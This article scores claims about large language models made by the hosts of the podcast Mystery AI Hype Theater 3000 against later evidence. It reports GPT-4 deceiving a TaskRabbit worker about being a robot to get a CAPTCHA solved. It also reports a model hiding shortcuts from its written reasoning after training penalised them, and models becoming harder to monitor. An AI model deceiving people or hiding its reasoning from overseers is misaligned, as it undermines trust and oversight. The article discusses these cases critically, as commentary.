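# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000: how Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's claims about AI have held up

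## The podcast, its central argument and the scoring method

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 is a livestream and podcast in which the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read aloud and mock texts about artificial intelligence, mostly research papers, company announcements and essays. Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who works in computational linguistics. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and used to be on Google's Ethical AI team. Their usual target is the large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Since 2022 the hosts have made many claims about what LLMs are, what they cannot do and what companies would do with them, and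 enough time has passed to check some of those claims against events.

The show started more or less by accident. Bender, Hanna and three co-authors had a group chat left over from writing two papers together, and Bender told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that they used it to share their exasperation in private. At some point Bender asked a similar chat how to respond to a bad talk that existed only on video. Margaret Mitchell, another AI researcher, suggested the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy in which a man and his robot companions heckle bad films. Bender and Hanna first tried this with "Can machines learn how to behave?", an essay by the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The website Medium listed it as an hour's read, and Hanna and Bender (2025) recalled that it was too long for Bender's usual reply, a thread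 of tweets. So they read it aloud on the streaming site Twitch on 31 August 2022, and needed two more sessions that September to finish.

Bender and Hanna had no plan to continue, but they did, and their feed lists the recordings as podcast episodes from 31 May 2023. A typical episode discusses one main text, often with a guest who knows the field, and closes with "Fresh AI Hell", a quick run through smaller AI stories that the hosts find appalling. Their book, *The AI Con*, followed in May 2025 and brought in new listeners. By that September the podcast had 250,000 downloads, about half of them from 2025. It was still running in late 2026, and its episode list includes one dated 16 November on the Democratic Party and the tech industry after the US elections.

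The comedy show is worth fact-checking because its hosts offer it as more than comedy. DAIR describes it as a stream that will "separate fact from fiction, and science from bloviation", and Bender told Hendrix she was pleased to hear that people were sending episodes to decision makers.

### Form without meaning

Most of what the hosts say about LLMs follows from a position Bender took before the show existed. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) distinguished form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they wrote as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. The paper argues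 that a model trained only on text is given expressions but never intents, so it has no way to learn the pairing, and more text of the same kind will not help.

In their famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus that is very good at statistics but knows no English and can't see the islands taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that at similar moments. Then a bear comes after A, who urgently asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

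The catapult example matters as much as the bear example, because it shows A finding the octopus's reply meaningful when she has supplied all the meaning herself. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a general account. It argues that people who read a text can't help imagining an author and what that author meant, even when there is no author. On this account, a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, with no reference to meaning. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The hosts later chose the term "synthetic text" for an LLM's output to deny that anyone means anything by it. If they are right, fluent output reflects the reader's habits and is no evidence that the machine understands.

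Bender and colleagues doubted that either fluency or a good exam score could show that a language model understands, and in 2021 they had evidence about exams. BERT, a Google language model, had done suspiciously well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. Its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers. On the show, Bender and Hanna turned this doubt into a standing demand for construct validity, which means evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam that is informative about would-be lawyers, for example, may be uninformative about a program.

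In its strict form, the argument covers less than the hosts' use of it suggests. Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained only on form. They allowed that text paired with photographs could teach a model some meaning, and that computer code containing unit tests (small checks that pair inputs with expected outputs) gives partial access to what the code does. The LLMs on sale in 2026 have had plenty of training beyond predicting text, so the 2020 argument does not automatically cover them. Bender still applies it to them, and said in September 2025 that companies will announce better versions but "fundamentally it's all the same on the inside."

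A second difficulty directly affects scoring. Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They conceded that if these programs ever matched ones that had seen translated examples, the result would seem to contradict their thesis. In that case, they concluded, accurate translation must not require understanding. That may well be correct, but no performance can refute a thesis that can accommodate any success this way. Performance can still refute the predictions people draw from it, such as that the octopus will be stumped by the bear.

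### Scoring people who rarely forecast

In April 2025, in *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) read out part of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. *AI 2027* had encouraged critics to put their disagreements on record, so that everyone could see years later who was right. Hanna did not want to debate people whose every premise she rejected, and Bender said "we're gonna ridicule them".

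When people ask Hanna what will happen once the AI bubble pops, she says (as of September 2025) that she doesn't know, that it's probably bad, and that she is not a labor economist. This answer is sensible and typical, but there is almost nothing in it to score. The hosts constantly describe AI, saying that a product doesn't work, that a test shows nothing, or that these systems can't do a particular task. These descriptions can be checked, with some care.

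Checking a claim starts with its exact words and the date it was recorded. The August 2022 episode reached podcast listeners in May 2023, and ChatGPT came out in between, so a remark that sounds obtuse for 2023 may have been reasonable when it was made.

Transcripts of the show can badly mislead about whose claim is being made, because people read other people's words aloud. On 7 April 2023, in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, Bender and Hanna (2023) discussed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In the transcript, Bender says "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human competitive at general tasks", but she was quoting the letter to mock it. Guests' claims also have to be separated from the hosts', as do other people's examples that the hosts retell. In the same episode, Hanna repeated an example about a botched legal brief that came from the law scholar Kendra Albert.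 The hosts also correct each other, so relying on the first statement alone can produce the wrong claim. When Hanna began recounting how GPT-4 had talked a gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites), Bender interrupted to object that the text presented this only as an illustration and that what had actually happened was unclear.

The next step is to interpret the remark. Spoken remarks are loose, so it helps to write down the least that the speaker is committed to and the most that a fair listener could take from the words. Bender said "all the same on the inside" while talking about the Google search feature that had recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, and she added that when such a system avoids saying something stupid, "that's by chance". At the least, she was saying that newer models still make things up, and at the most, that they are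 no more reliable than the old ones. These readings need different evidence and could easily get different verdicts. If she meant only that the newer model is the same kind of thing as the older one, counting errors can't test the claim.

After settling what each claim means, we compare it with what people could have known when the hosts spoke and with what is known as of December 2026. We then give it one of five verdicts.

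- *Held up*: the claim was right when made and the evidence still supports it.
- *Overtaken*: the claim was right or defensible when made, but later systems or events made it false.
- *Failed*: the claim was false when made, or it was a forecast that did not come true.
- *Unresolved*: the claim can be tested, but the evidence is mixed or not yet in.
- *Not testable*: nothing an AI system does would settle the claim, because it turns on a definition or a value.

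Most of the difficulty in scoring comes from the word "cannot". When the hosts say that LLMs cannot do something, they could be describing the models of the day or predicting that no LLM will ever do it, and they seldom say which. If a later model does it, the description is at worst out of date, but the prediction was wrong, so some claims need two verdicts.

The moral and political arguments, about whose work the companies took or who should answer for what a chatbot puts out, explain many of the claims but get no score. Jokes get no score either. A joke can carry a claim, as "the put your glue on your pizza machine" does, but that phrase is not a prediction about recipes.

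Selection is a worse problem and can't be fully solved. By May 2026 the feed held 77 episodes, most of them about an hour long. From that much talk, a reader could pick twenty mistakes or twenty correct calls, depending on their view of the hosts, and either list would be accurate. Remarks also tend to be remembered because later events made them look foolish or prophetic, which skews any list. The best one can do is to choose claims that mattered to the hosts' case and to take hits and misses from the same topics. Even then, a tally of the verdicts can't show that the hosts were right, say, 60 percent of the time, because nobody knows how many checkable claims they made in all, and the percentage would mostly reflect how the list was chosen.

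### A worked example: ChatGPT outside English

On 7 April 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hanna commented on a footnote in its system card, the document in which the company described the model's risks and safeguards. By her summary, OpenAI had designed the safeguards in English and from a US point of view, and had not tested them robustly in other languages. She said that using ChatGPT "for anything not in English" was "probably going to be a shitshow."

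The words are her own, not a guest's or a quotation from someone else's text. They are a crude joke but also a sincere warning. On the weakest fair reading, she meant that GPT-4's safeguards would work less well in some other languages than in English. On the strongest, she meant that ChatGPT would do ordinary work badly in most languages other than English. "Probably" softens the claim on either reading but doesn't excuse it if it is wrong, because a listener deciding whether to use ChatGPT in Portuguese would have taken her to be advising against it.

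The footnote concerned safeguards. It supports the weak reading up to a point, although the lack of a test doesn't show that the safeguards failed, and it doesn't bear directly on whether GPT-4 could summarize a letter in Polish. There were broader reasons for pessimism. Bender and colleagues had noted in 2021 that only 7 percent of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was in languages other than English. They also cited an estimate that over 90 percent of the world's languages, with more than a billion users, had little or no support from language technology. But the same paper also gave some reason for optimism. A version of BERT trained on 104 languages performed unevenly across them, but for four languages with little available text it beat models trained on comparable amounts of data in a single language at tasks like labeling parts of speech. Training on many languages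 together seemed to help those with little text. In April 2023 it was therefore reasonable to expect GPT-4 to perform worse in other languages than in English, but it was a guess that it would perform disastrously in all of them.

Judging the claim requires scores by language from two periods. The strong reading was false from the start if GPT-4, as it stood in 2023, did ordinary work well in most of the languages tested. If GPT-4 did badly, results for the models of 2025 and 2026 determine whether the verdict is *held up* or *overtaken*. The weak reading needs a separate measurement of how often the safeguards fail in each language, because a model can pass a translated exam in Bengali and still answer a dangerous request that it would refuse in English.

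An average score across languages would also be inadequate, because tests tend to cover languages with plenty of text, where a model is most likely to score well. Bender and colleagues gave Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and Sudanese Arabic as examples of languages for which nobody was building large models. A high average over two dozen big languages would refute the strong reading, which was about most uses, but a Dhivehi speaker would learn very little from it.

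The hosts returned to the subject in September 2026, in an episode on Indigenous language technology with Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media. They discussed what goes wrong when large tech companies bring their own "solutions" to it. The episode suggests that the hosts' concern continued after GPT-4, but it doesn't measure the problem. On the footnote and the 2021 paper alone, the remark is *unresolved* on both readings. The strong reading is easier to refute because Hanna extended a note about untested safeguards into a warning about every use of the product. A good set of 2023 scores on ordinary tasks would be enough to make it a failure.

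## Claims about what language models cannot do

Bender and Hanna make two kinds of claim about the limits of LLMs, and on the show they switch easily between them. Often they say only that a company hasn't shown its model can do something, but at other times they say that no such model could do it. A company needs better evidence to answer the weaker claim, while a single working system refutes the stronger one.

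### Galactica and designing for accuracy

In November 2022 Meta released a demo of Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific papers. Its developers advertised that it could summarize the literature, solve math problems and write scientific code. The demo stayed online for 72 hours. On 23 November Bender and Hanna (2022), in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, went through the website and the accompanying paper. Hanna found a score of 36 percent for economics in the test results, and a viewer trained in chemistry said that someone who got only 79 percent of their chemical formulas right would probably be dead. Bender said Meta had mistaken "the form of research output for the content of research output", applying her argument about form and meaning to a product.

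The hosts' judgment of Galactica held up, and Meta's small print largely supported it, warning that language models give no guarantee of truthful output. Bender went further and said the model "couldn't be designed to be accurate because that's not something that you can do". When a viewer asked how Meta had measured the bad results, she found it a strange question to ask about a system built to make things up. In her view, even a right answer is made up and just happens to match the world. Someone who holds this view has little reason to track how often the answers are right, and that rate has risen a great deal since 2022.

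She is still right if she meant that predicting text never guarantees truth. But if she meant that nobody could deliberately build an LLM to get science or mathematics right, the claim failed. The evidence against it starts with o1 and is clearest in the mathematics of 2026.

### GPT-4: an unread paper and an unexplained CAPTCHA

Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, 154 pages of tests and sample outputs. Bender and Hanna dismissed it in their episode of 7 April 2023. Bender called it "a whole bunch of failed science that fails because there's no construct validity". She also said that she hadn't read all of it and wasn't going to waste her time on the large chunks that were GPT-4 output.

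Bender's objection doesn't require reading every page of the paper, and this part of her criticism held up. People who pass an exam tend to have related abilities that it doesn't test, but nobody had shown that the same was true of LLMs, so a high score didn't support any conclusion about the abilities the exam left out. Bender also followed a footnote and found that the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial with 52 signatories, which asserts that average IQ differs between racial groups. That is a fair reason to distrust the definition, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4 solved the problems put to it.

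The charge of "failed science" is aimed at the whole paper, not only at its inference from exam results to intelligence. GPT-4's outputs were also data about what it could do, and she declined to look at them. If it solved a problem whose answer was not in its training data, that shows it can solve that problem, whatever one thinks of the word "intelligence". On the evidence she gave, the charge is *unresolved*.

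Her doubts about the CAPTCHA story were more careful. OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4, and the center tested whether the model could act on its own and acquire resources. According to the system card, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", writes that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse, then tells the worker it has a vision impairment.

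Bender wanted to know what the prompts were. She pointed out that a model returns a string of text in response to another string rather than sending messages, and the card didn't make clear which strings went to the worker and which ones only the researchers saw. Hanna concluded "Oh so it didn't even do it", which was too quick, because the card described a task that the testers had tried with the model, and an illustrative example can be a real one. But Bender's complaint held up, because the phrase about prompting shows that somebody steered at least one step, and nobody can tell from the card how much of the ruse was GPT-4's own work.

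The point about strings also applies to the AI agents of 2026, which are models that use software tools to take a series of actions and finish a task. The model still only produces text. Software around it treats some of that text as commands, carries them out, and feeds the results back in as more text. In this way, OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). If a listener in 2023 took Bender's doubts to mean that an LLM couldn't run an errand involving a stranger on the internet, that conclusion has been *overtaken*.

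### The AI Scientist

Bender and Hanna were firmer about science. In the summary of *Science Is a Human Endeavor*, an April episode with the psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri, Bender and Hanna (2024) answer "Not likely" to the question of whether AI will someday do all our scientific research. A test case came that August, when Sakana AI and researchers at three other institutions announced the AI Scientist, which they called the first fully automated pipeline for scientific discovery.

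According to Sakana AI, its system brainstorms ideas in machine learning and checks whether they are new. It then edits code to try them out, runs the experiments, writes a paper on the results, and produces its own peer review, which informs the next round of ideas. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 383* that it "sort of works", with a question mark. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* reported that experts who read the papers found them trivial and poorly reasoned, and that some of the contents were made up. The developers defended the system by saying that hallucinations accounted for less than ten percent of the output.

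In an episode on 30 September 2024, Bender and Hanna explained why "fully automated, open-ended scientific discovery" can't live up to the companies' promises, according to the summary in the podcast's feed. Their claim held up for the system they discussed. A later version produced a manuscript that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop, where the bar is lower than at a main conference. That is a real improvement, but it is hardly open-ended discovery.

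The April answer is harder to score because of the word "all". "Not likely" would still be defensible if AI could do a large share of research, so the forecast is *unresolved*. The hosts' other remarks don't leave room for that much automated science.

### o1 and its "chains of thought"

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to produce a long stretch of intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before its answer. The company reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national math olympiad and beat people with PhDs on a set of science questions called GPQA Diamond. Six weeks later, in *OpenAI's Ridiculous 'Reasoning'*, Bender and Hanna (2024) read out the announcement and objected to much of its wording. Bender said that algorithms don't teach, that the model isn't learning, and that "it is certainly not thinking."

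Their criticism of the science test was specific and mostly fair. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Sixty-one contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork wrote and checked them. On the 198 questions of the Diamond subset, o1 scored 78 percent, the experts OpenAI recruited scored 69.7, and the earlier model GPT-4o scored 56. Bender replied that people doing PhDs don't spend their time on multiple-choice exams. They have to come up with a research question and find a method that suits it, and GPQA tests neither. This objection held up, because o1's score didn't show that it could do a scientist's work. The score did show that o1 was much better than GPT-4o at answering hard questions, since both models took the same test.

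Hanna joked about OpenAI's coding results, saying, "I too would like to have 10,000 submissions per every exam." OpenAI had entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it had ten hours to solve six problems and was allowed 50 submissions per problem. When the company raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored above the gold-medal threshold.

Bender also guessed at how the training worked, and her guess is a decent outline. She said the system extrudes some text, gets feedback, and extrudes more, with the feedback "just shifting probabilities in some direction". If the problems have known answers and the feedback depends on whether the model got them right, training makes correct answers more probable, including on problems the model hasn't seen if what it learned is general enough. Although this doesn't guarantee accuracy, any more than training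 chemists does, it is a way of designing for accuracy, which Bender had said in 2022 was impossible.

OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users and suggested that its staff could use them to "read the mind" of the model, assuming the text was faithful and legible. Bender broke in, "As opposed to just synthetic text that's been extruded?" She was right that nobody should take the chains at face value, but if she meant that they carry no information about how the model behaves, she was wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The text was therefore fairly informative about what the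 model was doing before the penalty, and much less so afterward. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, but also that no other method can yet fully replace reading it.

### Theorems, algorithms and proteins

Construct validity is a problem when people measure one thing to infer another, such as using a quiz to judge research ability. The most important AI results of 2026 don't depend on this kind of inference.

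On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

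Four days later OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). The first is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, as when a factory decides how much of each product to make. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the idea that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

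The disproof passed Lean, a proof checker, and the Navier–Stokes proofs are computer-checked too. To use a checker, someone writes the theorem in a formal language and the proof as a long series of small steps. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter who or what wrote it. People wanted the theorem itself, so they don't have to assume that the system that proved it has a mathematician's other abilities. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the problem, but this involves only one sentence of mathematics and would be just as necessary if a human had written the proof.

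Hanna's joke about the 10,000 submissions is also unpersuasive here. Examiners limit attempts because they want to learn about the student, whereas a mathematician with an open problem wants a proof. If a checker can pick out the one success, the 9,999 failures waste only money and time.

Checking the proof doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. How much credit the agents deserve for the September discovery depends partly on who is right, but the dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, and it doesn't involve the optimization results.

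Protein designs can be checked with laboratory tests. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on designs by its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). This is weaker evidence than a proof. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result isn't due to the language model alone, and a protein that binds its target still needs much more development to become a medicine. But a protein assembled at random would almost never bind a chosen target, so Bender's description of model output as inventions that sometimes happen to match the world doesn't explain a success rate of one in nine.

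Together these results refute the strong reading of her Galactica claim. They do less to weaken Hanna's complaint in the same episode that Galactica's makers had modeled their notion of science on physics and forgotten how different other fields are. The successes of 2026 are in areas where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and interview-based sociology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

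### Acting as if one understands

The hosts' best reply is that none of this shows understanding. On this view, an LLM can act as if it understands fluid flow, and even prove a theorem about it, while the meaning exists only in the minds of the people who read the proof. Bender and Koller had already made the same argument about machine translation.

This reply fits formal mathematics fairly well. The proof checker Lean compares symbols with rules, without reference to what a fluid is, so a proof it accepts is correct by form alone. Arguably, the hosts were right that what LLMs have is form, and people underestimated how much mathematics can be done with it.

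The reply protects two claims from refutation: "it's not thinking" and, from the Galactica episode, "No it's not reasoning. It's a transformer model." If thinking means having experiences, or doing what goes on in a human head, no theorem will show that a model does it, so these claims are *not testable*. But reasoning ordinarily means working from premises to a correct conclusion that wasn't known before, and in that sense the claim that LLMs can't reason *failed*.

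The word "reasoning" could be left to philosophers if the hosts used it only in a sense that performance can't disprove, but Bender also made a claim about accuracy. In the Galactica episode, she argued that because LLMs lack access to truth, nobody could build an accurate one. That argument works only if the lack affects performance. If an LLM could settle an open problem and still lack understanding in the relevant sense, a scientist can't use that lack to predict whether its next answer will be right. Replying that LLMs succeed without understanding therefore doesn't support the claim about accuracy, and the reply becomes less useful as a warning the more they succeed.

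### Two reviews of the book

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, disputed the premise that an LLM learns only form. His review of *The AI Con* for The India Forum, *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (Raju 2025), praised the book for scrutinizing the industry but found its account of the science badly incomplete. He asked readers to imagine a model that sees only records of chess games, written as pairs of squares, with no word for "pawn" or "queen". There are far too many possible positions to memorize, so a model that reliably makes legal moves must have picked up something about chess. Researchers ran this kind of experiment on a small scale with chess, then in more detail with the board game Othello. When they probed inside the Othello model, they found that it had formed a representation of the game, though it had trained only on lists of moves.

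This is good evidence that text can teach a model about the thing that produced the text. The hosts could answer that Othello is an easy case, because a list of moves fully determines the board, while no amount of writing about bears fully determines a bear. Raju extended the argument to language by counting possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of six tokens, far more than all the sentences ever written, so a model can't be replaying memorized text. That is correct, but a bad language model also produces new sequences, most of them nonsense. His argument therefore depends on his observation that LLMs respond *meaningfully* to long inputs they haven't seen, which he thought the hosts had trivialized.

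Raju also found it inexplicable that the book discusses AI in science but leaves out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Part of the prize went to researchers who used an AI model to make major advances on protein folding, a problem that had resisted progress for years. Because the book is about "AI" in general, anyone who relied on it to learn what AI had done for science would have missed the best-known example, which was public well before the book appeared in May 2025. The omission doesn't falsify the hosts' claims about chatbots, since the protein-folding model wasn't one, although it drew on algorithms first developed for language.

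The Substack review *"The AI Con" Con* is much angrier. Its author thought the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but had not advanced since, and pointed out that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. The most damaging objection is that they look only at the text-prediction stage and ignore what models gain from reinforcement learning, the training by feedback that OpenAI used for o1. That is a little unfair to Bender, who did discuss reinforcement learning on the show, though only as a detail that changed nothing. The review is weaker where it argues that neurons work the same way as ChatGPT because both learn by association, since a loose resemblance between brains and LLMs can't show that LLMs are good at anything.

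The reviewer also complained that Bender and Hanna answer the hope of AI-driven discovery with an example of a failed attempt, which proves as little as the early failures to build an airplane. If AI could already produce new mathematics, the reviewer asked, why not new science? Bender and Hanna had argued that, with systems trained on past data and practices, "the visible possibilities are narrow indeed." They were worried about whose viewpoints get into the data, and proving a new theorem doesn't address that concern. Read as a prediction that such systems would find little that was new, their statement held up for about eighteen months.

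## Claims about AI products in law, medicine, search, driving and work

Many of Bender and Hanna's warnings about AI products were about people who use a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a court filing or explaining a rash. These users usually have no equivalent of a proof checker, which catches a bad proof before anyone relies on it. The warnings are somewhat easier to score than claims about what LLMs can never do, because they concern particular products at particular times.

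### Law

In *Don't Be A Lawyer, ChatGPT*, recorded on 3 March, Bender and Hanna (2023) went through several texts about legal AI with Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer who teaches at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. One text was a paper by Andrew Perlman, a law school dean who had ChatGPT write nearly all of it in about an hour. It included a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, over a car accident in Massachusetts, which ChatGPT had addressed to the Court of Common Pleas. Albert found that Massachusetts had not had such a court since 1860, but Perlman's paper didn't mention this.

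Albert's explanation of why this matters was the best part of the episode. Clients can't easily judge legal work, so they tend to go by whether it looks like law, and ChatGPT is very good at producing text that does. Lawyers may miss the error too. Albert had corrected a lot of student drafts and had never seen one that named a nonexistent court, so supervisors don't think to check for that. Hanna imagined a person who can't afford a lawyer filing such a document, with "real devastating effects". Bender rejected the argument that a chatbot is better than nothing for people in that position.

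The warning held up. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, the group Hanna was worried about. Money doesn't prevent the problem either, since Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, submitted a filing with fabricated citations, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

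A list of bad filings can't show how often chatbots get the law wrong, because nobody counts the filings that people prepared with a chatbot and got right. Whether a chatbot is better than nothing for people without lawyers is therefore *unresolved*. Settling this would require comparing case outcomes for those who used one and those who didn't.

The hosts and Albert also made fun of DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, had planned to have a chatbot listen to a case in court and generate responses with GPT-3. Fortune (2023) reported that he called this off in January 2023, saying that state bar prosecutors had threatened him with six months in jail. He had also offered a million dollars to anyone who would let the software argue before the US Supreme Court through an earbud. Albert said that people who had looked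 into the company suspected it wasn't using AI in the way it claimed, if at all. One of them was Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal whose spare-time investigation the ABA Journal later described.

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint alleging that DoNotPay's service didn't live up to its advertising, which had promised "ironclad" legal documents. The proposed settlement required the company to pay $193,000 and stop misleading people, Techdirt reported. So the mockery held up, although the FTC's case was about one company's advertising and doesn't show that an LLM can't help with a parking ticket.

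Albert departed from the show's usual skepticism by predicting that an LLM could well pass the bar exam, because the exam mostly tests memory. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. Bender had already said that passing wouldn't make the model a lawyer, and Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations illustrate why.

### Medicine

Bender said in the law episode that she heard the "better than nothing" argument even more often about medicine. That August the hosts discussed Med-PaLM, Google's medical LLM, and how licensing-exam questions differ from real patients. An exam question states the relevant symptoms clearly, but a patient may not know which symptoms are relevant.

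Bean and colleagues tested almost exactly this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. LLMs given the full scenario named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, but people who consulted the same LLMs did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. The hosts' objection to exam scores held up very well here. Models newer than the 2024 ones tested may be better at asking for what the patient left out, but higher exam scores wouldn't be evidence of that.

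LLMs have done better when clinicians use them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi. For some clinicians, an LLM reviewed the notes during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterward didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so the benefit to their health is less certain than the reduction in errors.

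This result counts against a remark Hanna made in January 2024. She ridiculed the idea of using an LLM to interpret a blood pressure reading and asked why anyone would introduce one into that work, saying, "Especially for frontline workers, you're not going to." She was probably right if she meant only blood pressure readings, since a nurse can read the number. But if she was predicting that LLMs would have no use in frontline care, she was proved wrong within eighteen months.

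### Search

Bender's September 2025 remark that new models are "all the same on the inside" was about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. The remark held up if it meant only that newer models still make things up. Storm, an economist who shares much of the hosts' skepticism, estimated that leading models of early 2026 do so on roughly 3 to 8 percent of general factual questions. Even at 3 percent, a billion answers would include 30 million wrong ones, and a reader who has seen thirty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next.

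The error rate can be much higher on harder material. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sourcing. The study included Google's Gemini but not AI Overviews, though the task of summarizing web pages is similar.

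The strong reading, that new models are no more reliable than old ones, *failed*. A month before Bender spoke, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers with web search were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. The lower error rate also counts against her remark that such a system avoids saying something stupid only "by chance".

### Driving

On 21 April 2025, the hosts read aloud *AI 2027*, a scenario that listed "self-driving cars capable of navigating city streets" among existing technologies. "I don't think so," Bender said. She told Hanna that people in Mexico monitored the existing cars remotely and that the cars "get confused if you put an orange cone on their hood."

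This is the hosts' clearest factual mistake about a product. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was already selling rides in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin in cars with nobody behind the wheel. That same week, Alphabet told investors that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week. By early 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 a week.

Bender's details were more accurate than her conclusion. Protesters in San Francisco did immobilize robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and Waymo does employ remote staff. Waymo says that a car in a confusing situation can send them a question, such as whether a road is closed, while its own software keeps driving. Bender would have been right if remote staff were steering, but answering an occasional question is closer to what a dispatcher does for a human taxi driver.

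On the ordinary reading, then, the claim was false when she made it. She could have said correctly that every robotaxi company kept people on call for its service. How much this matters depends on how often the cars signal for help and what happens when nobody answers, which a count of paid trips doesn't show.

### Estimates of exposed jobs

The hosts made more claims about work than about any other field, and the evidence there is the most confusing. Bender and Hanna challenged two widely reported estimates in *An LLM Says LLMs Can Do Your Job* (22 January 2024).

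The first was OpenAI's *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title puns on "general-purpose technologies". The paper used a US government database of about a thousand occupations and the tasks in each. It counted a task as "exposed" if an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, and counted tasks that would need extra software separately. GPT-4 and people at OpenAI each labeled the tasks. The paper concluded that about 19 percent of jobs had at least half their tasks exposed. Bender summarized the method as "we're going to fabricate some data and then pretend that it means something".

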